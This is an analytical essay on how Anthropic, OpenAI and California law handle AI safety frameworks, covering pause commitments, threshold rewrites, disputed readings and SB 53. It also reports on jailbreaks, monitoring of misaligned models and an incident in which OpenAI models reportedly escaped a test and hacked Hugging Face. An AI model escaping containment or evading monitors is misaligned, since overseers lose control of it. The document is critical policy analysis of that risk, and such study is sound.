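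Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was many people getting access to a model without its filters. This was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats the filters every time, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so excluding them hardly affected the risk. This argument would have been just as good a year earlier, which counts in its favour. It is less convincing for an employee who steals the weights and posts them online, because everyone could then get an unfiltered copy.

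The timing makes the motive hard to judge. The old standard would have blocked the launch if Anthropic could not meet it. If Anthropic could already meet it, the company gained little from the change, and its stated reason is easy to believe. The changelog entry does not show whether Anthropic could meet the old standard. Anthropic could have removed much of the suspicion by publishing an assessment of whether its security did so.

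### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

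Anthropic's recommendations for developers can differ greatly from its own plans. One threshold covers AI that helps well-resourced teams create new biological or chemical weapons. For models above it, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even such teams could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about the fourth level of a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. Mowshowitz points out that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep risks low, a developer that does less is presumably not doing enough.

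Some commitments remained unconditional. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against amateurs who want to make known weapons, whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz therefore goes too far in saying that nothing in the text of version 3.0 is a commitment, although he is right that the company can change all of it.

Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically accelerate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or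 soon will, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then delay until it at least matches their precautions.

Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are all close to building such a model, and only one of the rivals has strong safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. The duty also lapses if Anthropic lacks clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, even if no competitor has released one. The press sometimes made the remaining duty sound stricter than this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop if a competitor had already released a comparable model.

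Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding hard to apply. Since March 2025 the policy had included a lower research threshold, for models able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The company added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and kept only the research threshold for dramatic acceleration.

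The public kept most of the information it would have received under the lower threshold, even though the change looks like a company removing a test just before failing it. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case about the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had already promised to write such reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and Version 3.0 continued the practice in a broader form. The public did lose a definite announcement that Anthropic's models had reached a level the company once thought worth marking.

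The new Risk Reports appear every three to six months and cover Anthropic's models, their dangers, their safeguards and why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic defends a decision partly by arguing that rivals create similar dangers anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for safety work. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in separate compliance documents.

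### How Anthropic changes the policy

The amendment procedure is the same in versions 3.0 and 3.4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the date it takes effect and record in the changelog how it differs from the previous one.

The board must consult the Trust about changes to the policy, but the policy does not require the directors to follow the Trust's view, respond to it or publish it. Even if every trustee had objected to version 3.0, the board could have adopted it, and the public might never have learned of the objection. The Trust does have some indirect influence, because Anthropic gave it the power to choose some of the directors.

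The Trust does have a veto elsewhere in the same policy. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026, the Trust has also had to approve the outside reviewers of those reports. Anthropic could have required the Trust's consent to amendments too. Because it did not, the board could delete these vetoes after only consulting the Trust.

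The procedure also sets no notice period, so Anthropic can publish a new version in the morning and release a model under it that afternoon. This satisfies Molina's condition that a party must announce its decision to end a commitment, but it gives customers, employees and governments no time to respond. The procedure also does not prevent Anthropic from changing a threshold while testing a model against it. The changelog must record what changed but need not explain why, although Anthropic has usually given a reason.

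The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes amendments, interprets the policy, and approves releases. Only amendments have to appear in the changelog, so the officer can reinterpret existing wording without recording the new interpretation there.

### The defence of version 3.0

Anthropic's main argument is that AI safety is a collective action problem, which no company can solve alone. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

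The strength of this argument depends on facts that nobody has established. A pause removes the risk from Anthropic's own new models. It increases the total risk only if rivals quickly take the company's place and are more careless, or if losing its position greatly reduces safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that he expects competitors to copy responsible practices because they compete for the same recruits and customers. If he is right, some rivals might also pause rather than take Anthropic's place. But they might equally copy the decision to drop a pause commitment, so Anthropic's influence would also make its revision more harmful.

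Anthropic also argued, in an announcement that The Indian Express quotes, that the old policy had achieved only part of its purpose. The company had hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies and that these would grow into industry standards or laws. According to Mowshowitz, the policy had led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and influenced state laws, but it had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models are, especially in biology, and governments had acted slowly.

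Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had argued for the revision, considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake, according to Mowshowitz, and prefers goals that the company aspires to meet. He was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, which may make it easier for him to see their faults but does not change what the company owed to people who had relied on those commitments.

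The announcement about Opus 4.6 gives some support to the argument that a rule requiring an indefinite halt discourages staff from finding that a model has crossed a threshold. By February 2026 Anthropic was basing its finding on subjective evidence. Suppose ten employees assess a model and five think it has crossed the threshold. If the only consequence is a longer report, they can easily record the doubt. If the company must stop work, those five will face a great deal of pressure. A rule with milder consequences may therefore produce more honest findings.

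But lighter consequences also make the findings less useful to the people the rule protects. Letting an outside assessor make the threshold decision would address the same bias without removing the duty to pause. Anthropic could reply that no organisation was ready to do this for the whole industry. It does recommend that third parties eventually judge developers' safety arguments, and its policy describes outside review of Risk Reports as an experiment.

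Finally, Anthropic writes that it always intended the policy to be a "living document". This is a fair answer to complaints about a changed test or threshold, but it does little to justify removing the central promise. A tenant whose lease lets the landlord update the house rules expects new laundry room hours, but would be surprised if the landlord could now enter the flat at night.

### Whether the escape clause answers the charge of broken promises

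Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's broken promises have made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Cohen's point about the littering king is a reason to reject the harsher complaint that a commitment the company could change at will was never a commitment. Until 24 February 2026, releasing a model in breach of the pause rule would still have been wrong, but the company faced no effective obstacle to repealing the rule.

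Mowshowitz's complaint that people had relied on the promises is stronger, and Amodei's account supports it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He does not name the pause commitment among these practices, but it was the most prominent promise in the policy. An engineer who took a lower salary in 2024 because of the commitment cannot undo that decision, even if Anthropic documents the change.

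Mowshowitz also cites two other critics. Peter Wildeford thinks that if Anthropic does not match the rules it recommends for everyone, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed. A commentator who writes as aysja uses the argument about incentives to reach a similar conclusion. In aysja's view, if a company does not trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, that is a reason to doubt self-governance in general. Version 3.0 may have reduced the incentive for Anthropic's staff to reach convenient answers, but they still write the Risk Reports and judge how the company compares with its rivals.

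A defender of Anthropic can point to an escape clause, which the policy had contained since October 2024, saying that the company might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. On this view, nobody could reasonably have relied on an unconditional pause, and version 3.0 only moved the exception into the main text.

If Anthropic had built a model above the threshold for automated research and could not yet show that the risk was contained, its duty would depend on what it knew about its rivals.

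| What Anthropic knows | Under version 2.2 | Under version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Must hold the model back | Must delay while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival that is close has strong safeguards | Must hold the model back | Must delay until it matches them |
| A rival that is close lacks comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards if the rival poses a serious risk, but must acknowledge the danger publicly | Has no duty to delay, but must explain its decision in a Risk Report |
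| The evidence about rivals is unclear | Must hold the model back | Has no duty to delay |

When a careless rival is close, the two versions lead to much the same result, and to that extent the defence succeeds. The old policy already had an exception that allowed Anthropic to continue if reckless competitors would otherwise overtake it. The versions differ most when the evidence is unclear. The old policy required Anthropic to hold back unless it could show that the exception applied, whereas the new one lets it go ahead unless there is good evidence that it has to delay. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies, so this difference could often decide the outcome.

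Anthropic also did not invoke the exception in February 2026. It described a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones press on, and wrote that this "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. An escape clause permits a departure only when its condition is met, so the chance that the condition may be met later did not entitle Anthropic to remove the rule under the exception. Removing it required an amendment, and Anthropic has to defend version 3.0 as one.

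The clause is an even weaker answer to people who relied on the first version, in which Anthropic said it would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency. The wider exception itself released the company from what it had told them, and the changelog did not list it among the notable changes.

In their mixed verdict for GovAI, Williams and Freund judged an honest weak policy better than a strong one the company will not follow. That still seems right about the choice Anthropic faced in February 2026, but it assumes the company would not have kept its old promise. Anyone who accepts that assumption can credit Anthropic for its honesty and also conclude that the promise had been worth less than it appeared.

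### The research threshold after version 3.0

The threshold for automated AI research became more important after February 2026, because both duties to delay depend on it. Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold twice.

Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers asked whether this meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity. The second is a lower bar, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified twice the progress. It also added that models would cross the threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. On its policy page, Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly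 change the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

The July revision made the threshold harder to cross. In April, Anthropic compared the pace of progress with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. In July, it added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained pace it had observed without such help. Progress now has to be at least twice as fast as each.

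As a hypothetical example, suppose capabilities have never grown by more than 10 points a year without significant help from AI. Suppose also that chips are now scarce, so Anthropic would expect growth of only 6 points this year without its AI tools, but with them it sees 13. That pace is high enough under the April wording, because 13 is more than twice 6, but not under the July wording, which also requires at least 20 points.

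The April version also required only that the trend "could lead" to still greater acceleration. In July Anthropic changed this to "seems likely to lead". It explained that it wanted to identify the beginning of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. If other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, there is a good argument that the pace will stay roughly constant. Someone with no launch planned could accept that reason. But people who wanted early warning of automated research lost some of it, and Anthropic made the change when its models were probably not far from the threshold.

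In November Anthropic determined that it had met even the narrower threshold. Zinner compares that announcement with the company's statement a day earlier that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had probably not met it. The two are compatible because the determination rests on what Anthropic expects of future models. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If only future models will cross it, Anthropic could read the policy as not yet requiring that review. However, the duty to delay when the company is in the lead also applies to a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

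Other revisions after version 3.0 tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. Until May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons applied to AI that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic lowered the required damage to a level comparable with the pandemic's, but raised the required capability: the model must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that makes a skilled team somewhat faster might have crossed the old threshold without crossing the new one.

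Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised to share the full Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Since July, it has promised them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change matters because Anthropic relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much. In the same revision, it agreed to disclose every redaction, at least in general terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which makes it easier to see several small revisions together.

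### Public goals in the Roadmap

Anthropic treats the goals in its Roadmap as targets it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments. It may change them, but it promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. This standard is useful because it identifies the bad reason for a change, but it leaves Anthropic to decide whether that was its reason.

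Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a public archive of goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". One entry concerns red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find weaknesses. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find ways round its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic expressed moderate confidence that it would succeed. It reported that it had reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

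The archive keeps the original wording, the target date and the company's earlier estimate of its chances, so readers can check a claim of success against what Anthropic first promised. But the comparison with the bounties is Anthropic's own, and a goal achieved early shows little about how the company treats one it is about to miss. The archive will be more valuable in that case, because Anthropic will have to put the old wording where anyone can compare it with the new.

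Anthropic also uses the Roadmap to add goals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October the company pledged to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development. It had come to think that measures on the speed of research might be needed alongside rules against releasing dangerous models.

### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic delayed the training of its next major model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its protection against theft and the reliability of its models' behaviour. It reassigned more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Amodei described the delay as a precaution and denied that any incident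 had prompted it.

Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic put off the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei promised to extend the training delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

These steps are evidence against the view that Anthropic would never again let safety interfere with its plans, and they weaken one of the arguments for version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, around the time of that revision, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In November Anthropic slowed down alone, at least for six weeks. Amodei considers six weeks substantial when only a few months separate the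 leading American developers. He still holds that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

Under the old commitment, Anthropic would have paused until its safeguards met requirements it had already published. In November the company instead chose the length of the delay, and it will decide whether the results are good enough to end it. A voluntary delay is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted at the time, but not of what they would do if they wanted to train the model and their own policy prohibited it.

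Amodei also announced an experiment aimed at AI systems that help build their successors. When Anthropic trains a model that advances its capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using that model to develop more powerful ones, so that researchers can examine it first. He recommends an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days in the legislation he proposes, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own.

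The difference follows from the reasoning behind version 3.0. A company that waits 90 days may fall behind unless the law makes its competitors wait too. Two weeks may also be enough to show whether such a period works in practice. Its value as a safety measure is harder to assess, because a problem that takes researchers a month to find would still be undiscovered when the wait ended. Amodei calls the company's measures voluntary first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until then, Anthropic can shorten or abandon the 14-day wait without amending its policy.

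## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its advance exception and its disputed readings

OpenAI has rewritten its safety framework far less often than Anthropic. It published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. In August 2026 it announced another rewrite. Since 2025, most of the argument has been about how to interpret version 2.

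OpenAI can amend its framework without prior board approval, which Anthropic requires for changes to its own. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal OpenAI body that reviews launches, recommends for or against a change, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. The board can reverse a decision afterwards.

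### The rival-release clause

An exception in version 2 lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer builds a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must meet four conditions to do so.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this, but the framework sets no standard for what counts as rigorous. The Safety Advisory Group would probably do the checking, because it already reviews other developers' models and the public evidence about their safeguards. If the rival's model is on sale, outsiders can check part of the claim by testing what the model will help people do and how easily they can get round its filters. OpenAI's announcement of the clause mentioned only a rival that "releases" such a system, but the framework also covers one that has developed it without releasing it. Outsiders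 could not test an unreleased model, and OpenAI might have little evidence beyond rumour.

OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly. If it relaxed a requirement and kept quiet, outsiders might never know that a statement was due, because many of the safeguards are internal, such as limits on which employees can access a model's weights. The framework sets no deadline for the acknowledgement and doesn't require OpenAI to name the rival or the safeguard it is relaxing.

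Third, OpenAI must assess that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI does not promise to publish its assessment, and an outsider could hardly repeat it without knowing how much harm each safeguard prevents.

This condition also lets small increases add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack to 2 per cent, and OpenAI calculates that relaxing its own safeguards would raise it to 2.1. OpenAI may reasonably call that increase negligible. A third developer with the same clause may then say the same about raising the chance from 2.1 to 2.2. Ten such decisions would bring it to 3 per cent without any developer breaking the condition.

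Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to validate that claim. This is the only condition that requires it to give outsiders evidence. Outsiders could attack both companies' filters and compare the results, but they could not compare protection against theft this way. How strict this condition is depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has put its weights online with no safeguards, almost any filter is more protective. But if two developers both had this clause, neither could lower its safeguards below the other's, so they could not take turns undercutting each other.

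A critique posted on the day of the revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clause. Its author did not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a careless rival's, but thought a public promise to do so was better than none, and that the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. That is an advantage of writing an exception in advance. So far, though, OpenAI's main disputes have been about the framework's ordinary requirements rather than the clause.

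### What else changed in 2025

OpenAI described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for safeguards. Some of the changes fit that description. The first version had one sentence about misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Version 2 added a requirement for safeguards against them when OpenAI uses a powerful model widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which is otherwise scathing about the company, calls this much better than before.

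The best-known category removed was persuasion, which version 1 had tracked alongside weapons and cyberattacks. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), Goldman and Kahn reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its new criteria, which limit the framework to what it defines as severe harms. It said it would rely on its rules against political campaigning and on investigations of misuse, and argued that many of these risks need a society-wide response.

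Critics disagreed about the removal. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a second critique, objected that no society could cope with the persuasive ability that version 1 had described as Critical, even with advance warning. The first critique said the removal seemed right, but expressed some worry about models that manipulate and deceive. Since even hostile readers were divided, the removal is weak evidence of evasion. In May 2026 "harmful manipulation" reappeared as a category in OpenAI's separate framework for meeting its legal obligations, but the company called its approach exploratory and set no working threshold.

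OpenAI narrowed other promises with less publicity. In version 1, it said that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results. Under version 2, it will seek outside evaluation if it decides that a launch warrants it and if good testers are available. The first critique calls the new wording "weaker but more honest" because its author thinks OpenAI had ignored the old promise. In version 1, OpenAI also said it would test versions of its models fine-tuned (trained further) to be better at particular kinds of misuse. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when the company plans to release a model's weights.

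OpenAI's change log for version 2 lists twelve key changes. It records that the company moved persuasion out of the framework, downgraded nuclear risks to a research topic and gave lower priority to safety drills. It doesn't mention that OpenAI weakened its audit promise, and it describes the change to testing as "more detail". Readers had to compare the two versions of the framework line by line to find out what OpenAI had stopped promising.

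### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for such a model. If so, OpenAI might also have violated a new California law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

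OpenAI denied this, and Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) that the company was confident it had complied. Its defence relied on a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could be read as requiring these safeguards for internal use of every model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

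Three passages in version 2 bear on the question, and each reading has to make sense of all of them.

| Passage in version 2 | If the duty covers every model with High cyber capability | If the duty also depends on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The list of safeguards for High cyber capability includes safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The passage means what it appears to mean | The passage leaves out a condition |
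| The description of the risk refers to models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | The passage gives a reason for the duty | The passage supplies the missing condition |
| OpenAI can show that a misaligned model is safe by showing that it lacks autonomy | Low autonomy is one way to meet the duty | The passage is mostly redundant, because a model without autonomy needs no such safeguards |

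The first and third passages favour the broader reading. The second gives OpenAI a reasonable argument, since the reason for a duty can help show how far it extends. A model that cannot act alone for long is less able to sabotage its developer, so a limit based on autonomy would make sense even to someone with no launch planned.

But the broader reading already allows for such a model. If OpenAI can show that a model lacks autonomy, it has dealt with the risk and can use the model internally. The readings therefore differ mainly when nobody is sure whether a model can act alone. Under the broader reading, OpenAI needs evidence that it cannot, while under OpenAI's own reading the duty arises only once there is reason to think that it can.

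In this case nobody was sure. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, backed by its own experts' judgement. Its conclusion had some support, since the model solved none of the realistic, multi-step cyberattack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI itself saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy".

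OpenAI also used two standards of proof in the same document. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. On autonomy, however, it relied on having no evidence yet that the model had the ability. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been required even under its own reading of the framework.

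For about five months, OpenAI had monitored its employees' use of Codex models for signs of misbehaviour. But the monitoring reviewed actions after the model had taken them, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for the formal report the framework calls for. The company therefore needed its narrower reading of the framework to say that it had complied.

Opinions differ on whether the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that it did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, but Gallagher was writing for The Midas Project, which had made the allegation. Better evidence for OpenAI's side comes from *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which noted ten months before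 the dispute, when nobody had a launch to attack or defend on that point, that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that the text was not clear.

The ambiguity was therefore probably real, but it only partly excuses OpenAI. The company wrote the text, had ten months to clarify it, and resolved the doubt in its own favour in the document that announced the launch. For similar reasons, courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. OpenAI could have published its interpretation before it knew how GPT-5.3-Codex would score, or kept to the broader reading until it amended the text. It did at least disclose the new reading, so critics could challenge it. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the matter before the launch, and the California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

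The question came back in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026), Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now. The models had reportedly worked alone for days, which seems to satisfy even OpenAI's narrower condition. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The incident shows the weakness of a duty that begins only once the developer has recognised the danger, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

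### The halt rule and the rewrite of August 2026

If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, version 2 instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI postponed defining the Critical standard, and wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

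Several experts told Nolan in July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack appeared to have reached the Critical level. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but conceded that it was open to argument. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold.

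On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. It introduced stricter security controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

Whether a partial halt was enough again depends on how the rule is read. OpenAI could argue that the duty did not arise until it was confident that Astra was Critical, which it announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). That would be hard to reconcile with its practice in February, when "cannot rule out" was enough to treat a model as High. Or it could argue that the new controls were the missing Critical standard. The halt would then have ended almost as soon as it began, because the rule requires OpenAI to specify safeguards but not to publish them or get outside approval.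 A separate provision requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do. The company's two August posts about Astra do not mention the instruction to halt or explain how OpenAI had satisfied it.

The second post, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), appeared on 18 August and announced the rewrite. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. It also reported that its new precautions had delayed some of its work. It had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other Astra projects were waiting until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

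OpenAI had also extended its monitoring. Automated detectors now checked the most capable models as they worked, during training and tests that involved tools, and passed anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, the company expected them to stop the activity. For Astra, the monitoring covered all tool use.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Constantin calls it "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it a little, because the figure does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing. It is still a large amount for a company short of time and chips.

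The best evidence that OpenAI was tightening its standards is how much it gave up to do so. A company that only wanted to get round its rule could have reinterpreted it, as in February, and given up almost nothing. Customers also had to accept some of the new precautions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the released model might flag legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work was unrelated to cybersecurity.

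OpenAI took these steps just after its models had attacked another company, when doing nothing would also have hurt OpenAI, so they are weaker evidence of what it would do without such an incident. It also described them in blog posts, and until they become part of the framework, it can reduce the monitoring without amending the framework.

The order of events also counts against the company. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Two weeks earlier, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that the next version of the framework was still in preparation. There is no clear sign that OpenAI has published it since, and the company's September announcements paraphrase version 2's definition of Critical. OpenAI had written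 only that it expected to update the text first, which is weaker than a promise. But that statement had the same purpose as Anthropic's abandoned promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3.

OpenAI's legal framework defines its highest cyber tier in almost exactly the words that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework uses for Critical, but does not repeat the instruction to halt. OpenAI promises to publish and justify material changes to the legal framework within 30 days. It has made no such promise for the Preparedness Framework, which contains the halt rule and which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach.

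In February, OpenAI promised that a future version would state explicitly that the safeguards against misalignment depend on long-range autonomy, which would loosen the current wording. This change may matter less now that its models can work alone for days. What happens to the halt rule will matter more. If version 3 replaces it with a detailed and demanding Critical standard, OpenAI will have supplied what version 2 left out, but only after putting a Critical model on sale.

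## Laws that hold companies to rules they wrote themselves

For more than two years after Anthropic published the first safety framework, no American law required a developer to follow its own framework. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must now write a framework and follow it, and the state can sue them if they don't, but they can still change the framework.

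### What California requires

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the month the bill became law, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and listed what legislators had removed to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also decided that developers need not publish their risk assessments of models used only inside the company, and that the state's emergency office would receive confidential summaries instead.

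The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the internal use of models and the updating of the framework itself.

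The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report summarises the risk assessments made under the framework, the role of outside evaluators in them, and the other steps the company took to fulfil the framework. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

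Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Act protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and they may be the only people who know about it.

### What the law binds and what it leaves free

The framework in the earlier example has the rule "no release above threshold T without safeguard S". A developer that releases a model above T without S now breaks the law as well as its own policy. But the developer may raise T or delete the rule. California set no minimum that would prevent either change, and nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

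The developer must publish its reasons for a material change, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. The Act gives no power to reject weak reasons, so a company that wrote "the old rule would have delayed a profitable launch" would apparently comply. The developer may redact parts of the justification to protect trade secrets or public safety, if it describes the kind of material it removed and keeps the full version for five years.

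The Act has more effect on the less open ways of escaping a rule. A waiver that the framework doesn't provide for is now a violation. Reinterpreting a rule is also riskier, because the Attorney General can dispute the company's reading in court and a judge can decide who is right. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, could in principle have gone to a judge. But a judge can do little to enforce a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, so the threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to write vague rules.

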